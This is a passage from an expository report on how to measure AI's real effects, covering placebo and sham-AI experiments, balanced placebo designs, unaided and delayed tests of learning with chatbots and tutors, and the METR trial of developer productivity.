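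Relief could still be some evidence of truth. As with Aha experiences, its value depends on how much more often true interpretations bring relief than false ones do. To measure the two rates, researchers would have to know which interpretations were true, which is what's in doubt. The breathing trial comes close, because patients got equal relief from treatments based on contradictory theories, but those theories were about carbon dioxide, not anyone's past. In *Talking Cures and Placebo Effects* (2008), Jopling claims only that placebos are sometimes responsible for the changes people experience in these therapies, but that is enough to show that relief doesn't prove an interpretation true.

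### Stories that help without being true

The psychoanalyst Stephen Mitchell accepts that an interpretation can succeed without being true, and he does not see this as a failure. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he compares analysis to writing history, where several good accounts of the same period can coexist. In his view, an interpretation should be "useful, immediately graspable, and enriching".

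This is a strong reply when there is no single true story. The man may have left his partners for a dozen reasons, and a therapist has to emphasise some of them. But the therapist, like a historian choosing what to emphasise, still has to get the facts right. People also act on what they believe about their past. If the man wrongly concludes that his mother neglected him, he may stop visiting her, and she will suffer. Unless his therapist tells him that the story is only meant to be useful, he will take it for a fact.

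Jopling (2013), in *Placebo Effects in Psychiatry and Psychotherapy*, lists this narrative criticism and a second one, that the idea of a placebo does not carry over from pills to talk therapy. The second criticism affects the name more than the argument, because relieving distress does not make a false belief true, whatever we call it.

### Insight and recovery

Defenders of insight can also point to evidence that clients who gain more of it do better. In 2018 the *American Journal of Psychiatry* published the first meta-analysis of this question, which pooled 23 effect sizes from 22 studies with 1,112 patients. The average correlation between insight and outcome was 0.31, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.22 to 0.40. If both follow a bell curve, about 60% of clients with above-average insight would have above-average outcomes, compared with about 40% of those with below-average insight.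 *Insight Into Insight in Psychotherapy* (2018), Per Høglend's editorial on the study, notes that this correlation is about as strong as the one between outcome and the working relationship of client and therapist.

The correlation does not show that the insights were accurate. The meta-analysis defined insight as the client's understanding of matters such as how past experiences relate to present ones. Clinicians rated this in most of the studies and clients rated themselves in the others, but such ratings don't test the insights against independent evidence about the client's life. A clinician who believes that the man's mother explains his behaviour will probably rate him as more insightful once he agrees. Placebo insights could therefore receive high ratings, and they would contribute to the correlation if they brought relief.

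It also does not show that insight caused the recovery. People may find it easier to reflect on themselves once they feel less depressed, or a good relationship with the therapist may produce both insight and recovery. Some studies measured insight and outcome in the same session. Others compared the change in insight with the change in outcome. This is better evidence, but it may still not show which change came first.

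Høglend and colleagues have stronger evidence that insight helps people recover. They studied *transference work*, in which client and therapist discuss the relationship between them. It substantially increased clients' insight during therapy, and their outcomes improved afterwards. This order suggests that the insights contributed to the improvement, but it doesn't show whether they were true, because a placebo insight would also come before the relief it brings.

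### Feeling better, being better and being right

Suppose the woman who quarrelled with her sister asks a chatbot why she gets so angry. It suggests that she has had to be the responsible one since childhood. She finds this convincing and says the conversation helped. An evaluator could interpret her statement in three ways, each requiring different evidence.

| Claim | Evidence that would support it |
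|---|---|
| She feels better | Her own report at the time |
| She is better | Her mood, sleep and dealings with her sister over the following weeks |
| She now believes something true about herself | Evidence from outside the conversation, such as old letters or other people's memories |

The evaluator also needs a comparison group to tell whether the chatbot caused an improvement. To tell whether the insight caused it, rather than the attention, that group must receive similar attention without the insight. Even a perfect trial of the user's mood and sleep would not show whether the explanation is true. She could recover while believing a false account of her childhood, or feel worse because she has correctly realised that she started a quarrel.

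She could test the explanation by working out what else it predicts. If she is angry because she always has to be the responsible one, she should also resent colleagues who leave their work to her, and be calmer with people who do their share. A diary she starts now would be weak evidence, because the chatbot has told her what to look for, so it would be better to check messages she wrote before the conversation.

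## Testing how much of AI's help is expectation

A dummy pill works as a comparison because patients can't tell it from the real one. Researchers can use the same approach with AI that adjusts a task in the background, because users can't easily see whether it is doing anything. The researchers tell users they have AI support but provide none, a setup called a *sham AI*. If people do better with a sham AI than with nothing, the improvement is a placebo effect.

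### Sham AI in the laboratory

In *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (2022), Kosch, Welsch and colleagues asked people to unscramble words online. They told some participants that an AI would read stress from their webcam picture and adjust the difficulty accordingly. The webcam was on, but the software analysed nothing and the difficulty never changed.

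The first experiment had 369 participants, of whom 255 remained after exclusions. Some were told that they had no support, some that an AI was adapting to their stress, and some that it was adapting to their errors. Only the people told that the AI was adapting to their errors expected to do better than those told they had no support, and only they rated their performance higher afterwards. The three groups solved 71%, 68% and 71% of the puzzles, and these rates did not differ reliably.

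In the second experiment, 100 people (75 after exclusions) did 40 puzzles with the webcam sham and 40 without it. They expected to solve about 24 with the sham and 21 without, but solved just over 24 either way, so their main error was underestimating how well they would do without it. Even after finishing both sets, they thought they had done better with the sham.

Kloft, Welsch and colleagues (2023), in *AI enhances our performance*, found a small change in performance when people believed an AI was helping them. Each of 64 participants completed 400 trials, in which they saw a letter for a twentieth of a second and chose which of two letters it was. They wore electrodes on their fingers, and for half the trials they believed that an AI was adjusting the pace to their stress. The pace was random throughout. When they believed the AI was active, participants answered in 604 milliseconds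 on average instead of 611, and got 90.07% right instead of 89.35%.

People thought the difference was much larger than the real one, which was between one and two answers. The scores they estimated before and after the task averaged 142 out of 200 with the AI and 130 without it, an advantage of nearly 13 answers.

People became both faster and more accurate, so they were probably concentrating harder, not trading accuracy for speed. But only 27 of the 64 said they had fully believed in the AI, and the gain was no smaller among the doubters, which we wouldn't expect if belief caused it. People reported their belief after learning about the deception, though, so some may have claimed doubts they didn't have at the time.

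Kloft and colleagues also tried to lower expectations by telling half the participants that the AI was unreliable and had made earlier users perform worse. These participants still expected to do better with it. In an online follow-up, 90 people read the negative description. Those who first had to pass a quiz on it were less optimistic but still expected to be faster with the AI. An evaluator therefore can't count on a negative description to remove expectations.

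### Why an AI label on a mouse changed so little

Companies sometimes exaggerate the AI in their products, a practice known as AI washing. Von Felten, Müller and Schöning (2026), in *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes*, tested its effect with an ordinary computer mouse. In one round, 28 students used the mouse to click on targets of various sizes at various distances. In another, they believed an AI was predicting and smoothing their movements. In a third, they rested their other hand on a dummy sensor that supposedly tuned the mouse to their heart rate and sweat. The researchers staged a small connection fault to make the set-up convincing.

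The researchers measured performance with Fitts' law, a standard model of pointing. A target of width W at distance D has a difficulty of log₂(2D/W) bits, so doubling the distance or halving the width adds one bit. Dividing difficulty by the time taken gives *throughput*, which they adjusted for how widely the clicks were scattered.

| Average result | Plain mouse | "Predictive AI" | "Biosensor AI" |
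|---|---|---|---|
| Expected performance (1 to 7) | 3.61 | 5.57 | 5.64 |
| Workload, rated afterwards (0 to 100) | 39.2 | 37.6 | 35.7 |
| Usability, rated afterwards (0 to 100) | 83.2 | 82.7 | 73.3 |
| Throughput (bits per second) | 5.54 | 5.57 | 5.60 |
| Clicks that missed | 9.0% | 8.2% | 9.0% |

Only expected performance differed reliably. Usability seemed to drop with the biosensor, but the drop was not significant in a test suited to the data.

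The three studies conflict less than they seem to. None of them found that a sham changed how demanding the task felt. In the Kosch and Kloft studies, the ratings that changed were those that asked people to compare their performance with and without the AI. Von Felten and colleagues used general scales of workload and usability, but several student participants said in interviews that the predictive mouse was smoother or faster. Asking about the AI may reveal beliefs that asking about the task misses. Familiarity could matter too, since people who have used a mouse for years already know how well they point with one.

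Sample size may explain the difference in measured performance. Kloft and colleagues found a speed gain of about 1%. A study of 28 people, planned to detect a medium-sized effect, would probably miss a gain that small, and throughput was 0.5% and 1.1% higher under the two AI labels. On short tasks like these, a label changes what people expect far more than what they achieve. A label might have more effect on mood, or on the willingness to keep going with a difficult course.

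### Crossing the description with the system

No participants in these experiments had a working AI, so the experiments show only the effect of the description. They can't show whether a working AI does more than a sham. Kosch and colleagues searched their field for publications on placebo effects and found 27, only four of which compared a working system with a sham.

The *balanced placebo design* answers both questions by varying what people are told independently of what they get. *Novel study designs to investigate the placebo response* describes its traditional use with alcohol, nicotine and caffeine. Half the participants get the drug and half get a placebo, and within each half some are told truthfully which one they got and others are misled.

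Suppose a school has software that picks practice questions for each student. In the real version an AI picks them, and in the sham version they come up at random. The school tells half the students in each version that an AI is choosing their questions and tells the rest nothing about AI. The average scores on a later test are:

| | Given AI | Given sham | Effect of the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Told AI | 72 | 66 | 6 |
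| Not told | 68 | 62 | 6 |
| Effect of expectation | 4 | 4 | |

Students in the same row get the same description, so the AI adds 72 − 66 = 6 points. Students in the same column use the same software, so expectation adds 72 − 68 = 4 points. An ordinary trial would compare students who know they have AI with students who know they don't. Its estimate of the AI's effect would be 72 − 62 = 10 points, including the 4 from expectation.

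The two effects add up here because the AI raises scores by 6 points whatever students believe. Suppose instead that students who were told about the AI and had it scored 70. The AI would then add 4 points for students who were told about it and 6 for those who weren't, so no single number would describe its effect.

This can happen with real treatments. Lund, Vase and colleagues (2014), in *Randomised Controlled Trials May Underestimate Drug Effects*, gave 46 volunteers four painful injections of salt water in the jaw. Two of the injections also contained lidocaine, a local anaesthetic. Volunteers were told about a painkiller before one of the lidocaine injections and one of the plain ones. Lidocaine given without their knowledge reduced total pain over time by about 4,650 units, and expectation alone reduced it by about 1,630. Together they reduced it by 5,455, less than the sum of 6,280.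 A standard trial subtracts the placebo effect from the total, which would put lidocaine's effect at about 3,830 units, 18% less than when it was hidden. The shortfall was only just statistically significant.

With AI, the error could be in either direction. Students who know that an AI chose their questions might take them more seriously, which would make the AI more effective, or they might assume that the software has done the thinking for them.

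### Where blinding works and where it breaks

*Blinding*, which means keeping people from knowing which treatment they have, can work well when an AI's output is simple. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Effect of a deep-learning computer-aided detection system on adenoma detection during colonoscopy*, tested software that spots bowel growths that can turn into cancer. Only an observer could see the software's output, on a second monitor, and the observer reported the alerts to the doctor. Neither doctors nor patients knew whether the system was real or a sham. Doctors found growths in 34% of patients with the real system and 28% with the sham, so doctors looking harder because they had AI can't easily explain the benefit.

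*Advancing Colorectal Cancer Screening* describes an earlier trial without blinding that found rates of 29.1% with AI and 20.3% without. Expectation may have contributed to the larger difference, but the two trials also had different patients and quite different rates in their comparison groups.

A chatbot is much harder to fake. Someone who asks for help with a letter and doesn't get one will notice the sham after one reply, but a sham that writes a decent letter has given real help. Hiding the use of a chatbot is also difficult, because a person has to appear to be writing the answers.

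In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) had people who believed a conspiracy theory about COVID-19 debate it with the same chatbot, labelled either as AI or as a human such as a journalist. Their confidence in the theory fell by 7 percentage points with the AI label and about 13 with the human one. The researchers had predicted the opposite, and an earlier study of conspiracy theories in general had found no difference between the labels.

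But Ballot and colleagues excluded 87 people who doubted that they were talking to a human, apparently about a third of those given the human label. The people who remained resembled those excluded in age, education and initial belief, but they may have been more trusting, and trusting people may be easier to persuade. Dropping doubters from only one group makes the groups less comparable than random assignment had made them.

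Other participants never notice the label. In *Perceptions of AI-generated informational texts and effects of the source*, 58.5% of the people who read a text with an AI label said afterwards that the text named no source. A trial that finds no expectation effect may have failed to create an expectation, so researchers need to ask what participants believed.

The design also requires researchers to deceive participants. *Deception in Research on the Placebo Effect* points out that people in two of the four groups get false information. Von Felten and colleagues had approval from an ethics committee, explained the deception afterwards and let people withdraw their consent. A committee can accept that in a study of a computer mouse, but it would have much more reason to object if researchers gave sham support to someone who had come for help with depression.

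### Substitutes for a sham chatbot

The most practical alternative is an active control in which people also chat with an AI. In the UK AI Security Institute's trial of personal advice, for example, the control group talked about hobbies. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) describes a longer version, in which people were randomly assigned to talk with ChatGPT about personal topics, non-personal topics or whatever they liked for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. Everyone had the same chatbot and the same daily routine, so the groups differed mainly in what they talked about.

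This comparison can't measure benefits that any chat with an AI provides. If talking about football lifts people's mood as much as talking about a divorce, the difference is zero even though both groups feel better. People may also expect less comfort from a chat about football than from one about a divorce.

Another option is to give both groups a chatbot under the same name, but run it on a weaker model in one group. This avoids having to present useless software as useful. It measures how much more the better model helps than the weaker one, which is useful to a company deciding whether to upgrade but not to a school deciding whether to use AI at all. Participants may still work out which model they have. A run of poor answers will also lower their expectations, so the two groups' expectations may differ by the end even if they were equal at the start.

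Researchers can also ask people how well they think they would do with the AI and without it. They should ask before assigning people to groups, because knowing their group may change people's answers. They can then check whether people who expected to gain more actually did. In the second word-puzzle experiment, expectations and gains had a correlation of 0.28, although the sham had no effect on average. This is weak evidence that expectation matters, because other differences between people may affect both their expectations and their scores. The mouse study showed no such relationship.

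*The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) asked 600 people to predict how long tasks would take alone and with help, and measured actual times in a separate sample, though 307 people took part in both. Some predicted times with help from an AI and others with help from a highly intelligent person, which shows whether people expect something special from AI or just from help in general. Using separate samples keeps the predictions from influencing the work, but makes it harder to tell whether the people who expected to gain were the ones who did.

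### Whether to subtract expectation

In the school example, the AI contributes 6 points, but a student who knowingly uses it gains 10. Real students will know they are using it, so 10 may be the better forecast of their gain. *Considering the case for an antidepressant drug trial involving temporary deception* similarly argues that people who know they are taking a drug are closer to ordinary patients than people in a double-blind trial are.

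Expectations can also reduce the benefit of AI's help. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, people rated advice as less empathic and less reliable when it was labelled as coming from an AI instead of a human, by a little over a quarter of a standard deviation. *AI can help people feel heard* (2024) tested the actual source of supportive messages separately from the source people believed they had. AI-written messages made people feel more heard than human ones, but people felt less heard once they realised that an AI had written them. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* reports that AI and human messages did equally well when they were labelled accurately. Someone studying which messages are better written should therefore report the AI's advantage, while a helpline that tells callers who is writing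 should expect no difference.

| Evaluation question | Comparison | In the school example |
|---|---|---|
| How much will students gain if the school openly adopts the software? | Told AI and given AI, against what they would otherwise do | 10 |
| Does the AI add anything beyond its description? | Given AI against given sham, with the same description | 6 |
| How much does the description add by itself? | Told AI against not told, both with the sham | 4 |
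| Is a new model better than the old one? | Both models under the same name | Needs another trial |

In the example, the 4 points from expectation are a real gain because they are points on a test. If students had instead rated how much they had learned, expectation might have raised only their ratings, and an evaluator would have good reason to subtract its effect.

Students in a trial who have just read an enthusiastic description of the software may also expect more from it than students who have used it for a year and seen it make mistakes. A school buying the software for several years would therefore be wiser to count on the 6 points than on the 10.

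## Measuring whether users understand more

Suppose a student answers twelve fraction problems correctly with a chatbot's help. She may now understand fractions, or she may have copied the chatbot's answers, and her score would be the same either way. To find out which happened, an evaluator has to give her another problem to solve without the chatbot.

Many evaluators don't measure whether users understand more. *Your Students Don't Use LLMs Like You Wish They Did* (Kobler, Clemson and colleagues, 2026) looked at ten recent computational linguistics papers that had tested AI teaching systems on real students. Nine relied on satisfaction surveys and students' own reports of how much they had learned.

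### Scores earned with the assistant open

Psychologists distinguish *performance* (how well someone does during practice) from *learning* (a lasting change in what they can do). An AI assistant can raise performance without increasing learning. Li, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance*, had people play the closing moves of the board game Othello against a computer. The 111 people who played with an AI coach finished with 27.3 of the 64 discs on average, against 21.5 for the 100 who played without it. Everyone then played two similar puzzles alone, and the coached group's lead shrank to a quarter of a disc (95% interval −0.58 to 1.09).

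Among the coached players, those who did better with the AI tended to do worse without it (a correlation of −0.31). One player asked the AI "Where?!" and then "now?" four times in a 68-second conversation. That player narrowly won with 33 discs, but averaged 24 alone. An evaluator who ranked the players by their assisted scores would have got the order of their skill partly backwards.

The same problem affects anyone who judges skill from finished work. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) followed 10,419 users of a competitive programming website. Programmers who use AI to practise better can produce the same AI-assisted work as those who use it to avoid practising. Contests that ban AI and supervise entrants in person seem to admit the programmers who practise and exclude those who don't. A company can't tell the two groups apart from its usage records. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects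 on Skill Formation* (2026) argues that such records cover huge numbers of people but don't show what any of them can do alone, while experiments show this for far fewer people.

### Tests that take the assistant away

In an *unaided test*, people who have been using an AI answer questions without it. Testing them beforehand is useful too, because people who find a subject hard may ask for more help. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) describes an experiment in which people solved logic puzzles first unaided, then with the option to request AI help, and then unaided again. People who had requested help did worse in the last round.

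Evaluators also have to make sure that people assigned to work without AI don't use it. Before their main experiment on programmers in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) ran four pilot studies. In the first, 35% of the people told to work without AI used it anyway, and about a quarter still did after stricter warnings. Shen and Tamkin then recruited people elsewhere and checked recordings of their screens. Undetected AI use would have made the two groups look more alike and could have hidden a real effect.

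A *delayed test* takes place days or weeks later. In an experiment by Roediger and Karpicke (2006), students read a passage and then either reread it or tried to recall it. Those who reread it remembered more after five minutes (81% against 75%) but less after a week (42% against 56%). An evaluator who tested them only on the first day would have recommended rereading, the worse method for lasting recall.

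A *transfer test* uses new problems that require the same idea. The Othello puzzles, for example, all rewarded players who avoided squares next to an empty corner, but each had a different best first move. Players could therefore reuse an understanding of why corners matter, but not a memorized move such as "play b7".

Evaluators can also ask people to write an explanation in their own words before they rate their understanding. A grader who doesn't know which tool each person used can then mark the explanations.

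Finally, evaluators can plant errors in a worked answer and see who finds them, a task close to checking an AI's work. Here too, people have to work without the AI. Singh, Brooks and colleagues (2026), in *Hint-Writing with Deferred AI Assistance*, asked 97 graduate students to find the mistakes in faulty programs and write hints for fixing them. Students who wrote a hint alone and then revised it after seeing an AI's hint found more mistakes than students who had no AI. But the groups did equally well on a test at the end of the course, so finding more mistakes with the AI's help was not evidence that students had learned more.

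| Test | What it can miss |
|---|---|
| Unaided test | Whether the knowledge will last, and how well people work with an AI |
| Delayed test | What people who don't come back have kept, and how much the others learned elsewhere in the meantime |
| Transfer test | Real but narrow learning, if the new problems are too different |
| Free explanation, marked blind | Skills that people have but can't put into words |
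| Planted errors | Whether people would look for errors if nobody had told them to |

### Learning more while feeling it less

*Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning* (2019) is the classic demonstration that students can learn more from a method while feeling that they learn less. Deslauriers and colleagues randomly assigned students in large introductory physics courses either to a lecture by an experienced, highly rated instructor or to a class where they worked on problems in groups and then got feedback from the instructor. Both classes covered the same material with the same handouts, and the instructors did not promote either method.

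Students in the active classes scored about half a standard deviation higher on a test of the material than students in the lectures, but rated their own learning about half a standard deviation lower. If scores follow a bell curve, a gain of that size would move the median lecture student to about the 69th percentile of the lecture group. Choosing between the two methods by students' ratings of their own learning would therefore have favored lectures, despite the lower test scores.

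Deslauriers and colleagues concluded that students mistook the extra effort for a sign that they were learning badly. The Hechinger Report's *College students often don't know when they're learning* adds that some students found the active classes "disjointed" and worried that nobody would correct their mistakes.

*Active Versus Passive Learning in Large-Group Sessions in Medical School* reports a randomised trial in which medical students judged their learning better, feeling they had learned more in the active sessions. They already had degrees, which may have helped them judge. In a survey reported in *Instructor facilitation mediates students' negative perceptions of active learning instruction*, 67.5% of students in classes with a lot of group activity felt they had learned a great deal, against 77% in classes with little. That difference is in the same direction as in the physics courses,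 but the classes may also have differed in their students and subjects.

The psychologist Robert Bjork uses the term *desirable difficulties* for conditions that make practice slower and less pleasant but improve what people remember later. Examples include spreading practice over several days, mixing different kinds of problems, and trying to recall an answer before looking it up. A difficulty is desirable only if the learner can overcome it and it exercises the skill being learned, so the difficulty of reading a badly written handout doesn't count.

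An ordinary chatbot removes many of these difficulties. Its user doesn't have to recall anything, choose a method or stay stuck for long. People will probably rate it highly for saving them that effort, even when the effort would have taught them something.

### Assistants that hand over the answer

Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, tested this with nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey, who practised mathematics in one of three ways. One group had only their usual books and notes. A second also had a chatbot based on GPT-4 that worked much like ordinary ChatGPT. A third had a tutor version that was given solutions and hints by teachers and told not to give away answers.

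During practice, students with the ordinary chatbot scored 48% higher than students with only their books, and students with the tutor version scored 127% higher. All of them then took an exam without AI. Students who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than the group with books. The tutor version's hints and restrictions prevented this harm, but its students did only about as well as the group with books, despite their much higher practice scores.

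The students who had used the ordinary chatbot did not think they had learned less or done worse in the exam, and those who had used the tutor version overestimated how well they had done. A school that relied on the students' opinions would have seen no reason to withdraw the ordinary chatbot.

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in adults after sessions of about 15 minutes. People solved fraction problems with or without GPT-5, then did three more alone. In the first experiment, those who had used the AI solved 57% of the final problems, compared with 74% in the control group. But that experiment excluded people who solved fewer than three practice problems, and weak participants with the AI could avoid exclusion by copying its answers. A second experiment instead used an unaided test at the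 start to decide whom to exclude. The AI group then solved 71% and the control group 77%, a smaller difference of about a fifth of a problem per person.

The second figure, which comes from 585 people, is more trustworthy. But the participants had nothing to gain from right answers, and the AI was removed without warning, so some of the drop may be due to irritation. Of the people given the AI, 61% said they had used it mainly to get answers, and this group solved 65% of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints or clarifications solved 76%, almost the same as the control group. People chose how to use the AI, so we can't tell whether asking for answers caused the difference, though the groups had started with similar scores.

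Professionals who are learning something new may face the same problem. Shen and Tamkin recruited 52 programmers to complete two tasks with a Python library that none of them had used. Half had an AI assistant that could write the complete solution. The AI group was not significantly faster, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions for the assistant. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. According to Anthropic, the AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%. The gap was largest on questions about finding faults in code. People without the assistant had run into more errors during the tasks, and fixing them probably taught them this skill.

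Among the programmers with AI, the four who delegated everything to it finished fastest, in 19.5 minutes, and averaged 39% on the quiz. The seven who asked only conceptual questions and fixed their own errors took 22 minutes and averaged 65%. The extra two and a half minutes seem worthwhile, though these groups are tiny, and more curious people may both ask better questions and learn more.

In this study, people's feelings matched their results, since the group without AI reported learning more. Both groups were asked after the quiz, which may have shown them what they didn't know. Melumad and Yun (2025) also found that feelings matched results, in experiments comparing language models with web search among more than 10,000 people. Participants looked up a practical topic, such as how to plant a vegetable garden, then wrote advice for a friend. Those who used a language model felt they had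 learned less and wrote shorter, more generic advice, which readers were less willing to follow. This held even when both groups had seen the same facts.

Melumad and Yun attribute the difference to the work of opening several pages and combining the information. Their outcome measure is a kind of free explanation, so it also depends on how much effort people put into writing. Someone who understands gardening well may still write a friend only two lines about it.

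### How closely ratings follow results

Eleftheriou, Pallis and Constantinides (2026), in *Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work*, tested four chatbots on 85 participants, mostly university students. One was a standard chatbot that gave complete answers, one asked participants to explain the material in their own words, one presented counterarguments, and one offered hints. Participants used their chatbot to learn an academic concept and to solve a puzzle about weighing coins. After each task, they rated their understanding and answered a question that a researcher marked.

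On the concept, users of the standard chatbot rated their understanding at 4.65 out of 5 and earned 1.90 marks out of 3. Students who had to explain the material rated theirs at 4.32 and earned 2.36. An evaluator who went by the ratings would have chosen the standard chatbot, although the differences in marks on this task could be due to chance. The evidence is stronger for the puzzle, where students who got hints outscored users of the standard chatbot by 1.14 standard deviations. An evaluator could not have detected this gap from ratings of trust and user experience, which hardly differed between the four chatbots. The experiment had no group without AI, so it can't show whether the standard chatbot was worse than studying alone.

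The Othello players' ratings were misleading about what the coach had added, though they partly reflected how well each person had played. After the puzzles they played alone, people who had earlier had the coach rated their success at 2.95 on a seven-point scale, against 2.51 for those who had not, even though the two groups had done about equally well. Within each group, people who rated themselves higher tended to finish with more discs. The correlation was 0.41, which means that ratings accounted for about 17% of the variation in scores.

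One player who tied for the best unaided score had lost the assisted game badly, with 19 discs. This player had asked about general principles and never asked for a move. But they complained afterwards that the coach kept prompting them to think about the opponent's options, and called it "not helpful".

In *Beyond Access*, Amanlou, Amou-Jafari and colleagues (2026) look more closely at who judges themselves well. They divided students in a Tehran statistics course into three groups for their practice assignments. One group had no AI, one could use a chatbot freely, and one had the same chatbot with training and rules, such as asking for the next step instead of the answer. Students took all quizzes unaided, as well as a final exam two weeks after the last quiz. Graders marked written answers without knowing the student's name or group.

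| | No AI | Unrestricted AI | Guided AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final exam (0 to 100) | 56.0 | 56.2 | 70.4 |
| Average self-rating minus exam score | +7.7 | −8.3 | +4.0 |
| Correlation of self-rating with exam score | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.90 |

Students who used AI freely underrated themselves on average, and their ratings were a poor guide to which of them understood the course. In the guided group, ranking students by their self-ratings gave almost the same order as ranking them by their exam scores.

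This is a promising result from a weak design. Only 37 students remained in the analysis, and the differences in exam scores were not statistically significant. With about a dozen students per group, a 95% interval for the correlation of 0.25 would run from roughly −0.4 to 0.7. Amanlou and colleagues did not assign students at random, and they moved four students between the AI groups based on how they actually used the chatbot. Students who follow rules carefully may also be better at judging themselves.

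People can also rate a tool highly when it gives them no clear advantage, even while they are using it. Fang, Asoulin-Handelman and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Guide Testing Without Generating Tests?*, asked 18 students to write unit tests, which are small programs that check whether other code works. Some used a general assistant such as ChatGPT, which could write the tests for them. Others used a tutor that only pointed out what they had not yet tested. Students rated the general assistant 4.7 out of 5 for helpfulness and the tutor 3.3, but tests written with the general assistant did not cover significantly more of the code or catch significantly more deliberately inserted faults.

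With so few students, Fang and colleagues could easily have missed a real advantage. Users of the general assistant were ahead on average, catching 85% of the faults versus 79% in one task and 92% versus 81% in the other. Because students had their tools throughout, the scores also don't show what they learned. Students reported no gain, rating their knowledge of testing at 3.0 out of 5 both before and after using either tool. People can apparently call a tool very helpful and still recognise that it taught them little, so evaluators should ask about helpfulness and learning separately.

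### Tutors that raised unaided scores

Some AI tutors have produced large gains on tests that students took alone. Kestin and colleagues (2025) compared an AI tutor with active-learning classes at Harvard. Nearly 200 physics students learned one topic at home with the tutor and another in class, with the topics swapped for half of them. Students learned more than twice as much with the tutor, typically in less time, and felt more engaged and motivated. The comparison was demanding because students already learn more in active classes than in lectures. However, the tests came soon after each lesson, and students at one selective university may use a tutor more diligently than most.

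In 2025 Google's LearnLM team and the education company Eedi also reported benefits from a trial with 165 pupils in British secondary schools. When pupils got stuck, they chatted either with a human tutor or with an AI whose messages a human tutor checked before sending. Pupils helped by the AI later solved 66.2% of new problems from the next topic, compared with 60.7% of those helped by human tutors alone. The new problems tested whether pupils could transfer what they had learned, and the comparison group had good help, but the trial was small and exploratory.

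People can learn from written help without any conversation. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* reports an experiment in which 274 people practised mathematics. Those who saw worked solutions written by ChatGPT gained 17%, while those who got no help gained 1.85%.

Reviews that combine many trials find a positive effect on average, but the results vary widely. *The Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence in Undergraduate Health Professions Education* pooled 12 trials of learning aids based on language models, with 955 students. Knowledge scores were 0.53 standard deviations higher with the aids (95% interval 0.13 to 0.94). In a new setting, the effect would probably fall between −0.81 and 1.88 standard deviations, so a school can't assume that its tool will help. The reviewers rated the certainty of this evidence very low.

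The successful tutors had some features in common. Kestin's tutor took students through a problem one step at a time and expected them to attempt each step. Its designers gave it correct solutions, so it was less likely to teach mistakes, and in the British schools a person checked every message. The tutor version in Turkey had similar features but only matched ordinary practice, so they don't guarantee a gain. Tutors also don't always need to hold back the answer, since the mathematics learners gained from complete worked solutions. Someone who doesn't know how to start may learn more from a good example than from being asked to try again.

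The trials disagree partly because their control groups did different things. In the experiments with fractions and with the Python library, the control group practised the skill that the test measured, which is much harder to outperform than watching unrelated videos, as the control group did in the GRE trial.

### If the assistant is always available

Someone might object that unaided tests measure the wrong thing. Few adults do long division by hand, and we don't judge calculators by how well people do without them. If people will always have an AI, tests should measure what they can do with it. *The calculator analogy* takes this comparison seriously and notes that large research reviews are generally positive about both AI and calculators.

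The objection is right about many uses. A traveller who needs one letter in Portuguese loses nothing by not learning the language. Someone whose heat pump has stopped may only want it fixed. Both would fail an unaided test even though they got what they asked for.

Unaided understanding matters when the person is responsible for noticing that the AI is wrong. Shen and Tamkin make this argument about programmers, who may have to approve AI-written code. Programmers who learned a library by delegating to the AI will be worst at finding faults, the skill they now need most. Calculator users need this skill less, because a calculator very rarely gives a wrong answer to the sum someone typed in. As AI improves, people will have fewer mistakes to catch, though the remaining ones may be harder to spot.

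Understanding also matters when people can't stop to ask an AI, as when a nurse has to react to a sudden change in a patient, and when they need one piece of knowledge to learn the next. A student who never understood fractions will struggle to follow an AI's explanation of algebra. And when a school or professional body certifies that someone has a skill, other people rely on the certificate as evidence of what that person can do without the software.

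An evaluator can test whether unaided understanding matters for a task. One group learns the subject with an AI and another learns it without one. Both groups then do the real task with an AI available, and some of the AI's answers contain planted errors. If the people who learned without AI catch more of the errors or finish with better work, their understanding was useful even with an assistant available. If the two groups do equally well, and nobody will have to do the task without AI, the unaided score matters much less.

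## Measuring whether decisions and work get better

Employers often care more about whether the finished work is better or arrives sooner than about what workers could do alone. Workers can misjudge this, even though they see the work and know roughly how long it took. In the best-known trial of AI at work, programmers were wrong about whether AI had made them faster or slower.

### Sixteen developers and 246 tasks

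Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) ran the trial for the evaluation group METR and reported it in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. They recruited 16 developers who had worked on their large open-source projects for an average of five years. The developers listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then determined whether they could use AI for each task. When they could, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models in early 2025.

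Before starting, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. After completing 246 tasks, they thought it had cut their time by 20%, but tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. The 95% confidence interval runs from 2% to 39% longer. Even if the true slowdown was only 2%, the developers overestimated AI's benefit by 22 percentage points. Outside experts' predictions were further off than the developers', with economists expecting a 39% saving and machine-learning researchers 38%.

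The measured times came from the developers' own logs of how long they spent on each task, and those logs contradicted the overall estimate they gave at the end. The developers were reasonably good at judging time in general, since their forecasts for individual tasks had correlations of about 0.6 with the times the tasks took. A developer can learn to tell long tasks from short ones by finishing many of both, but can't learn to judge AI's effect on speed this way, because nobody does the same task both with and without it.

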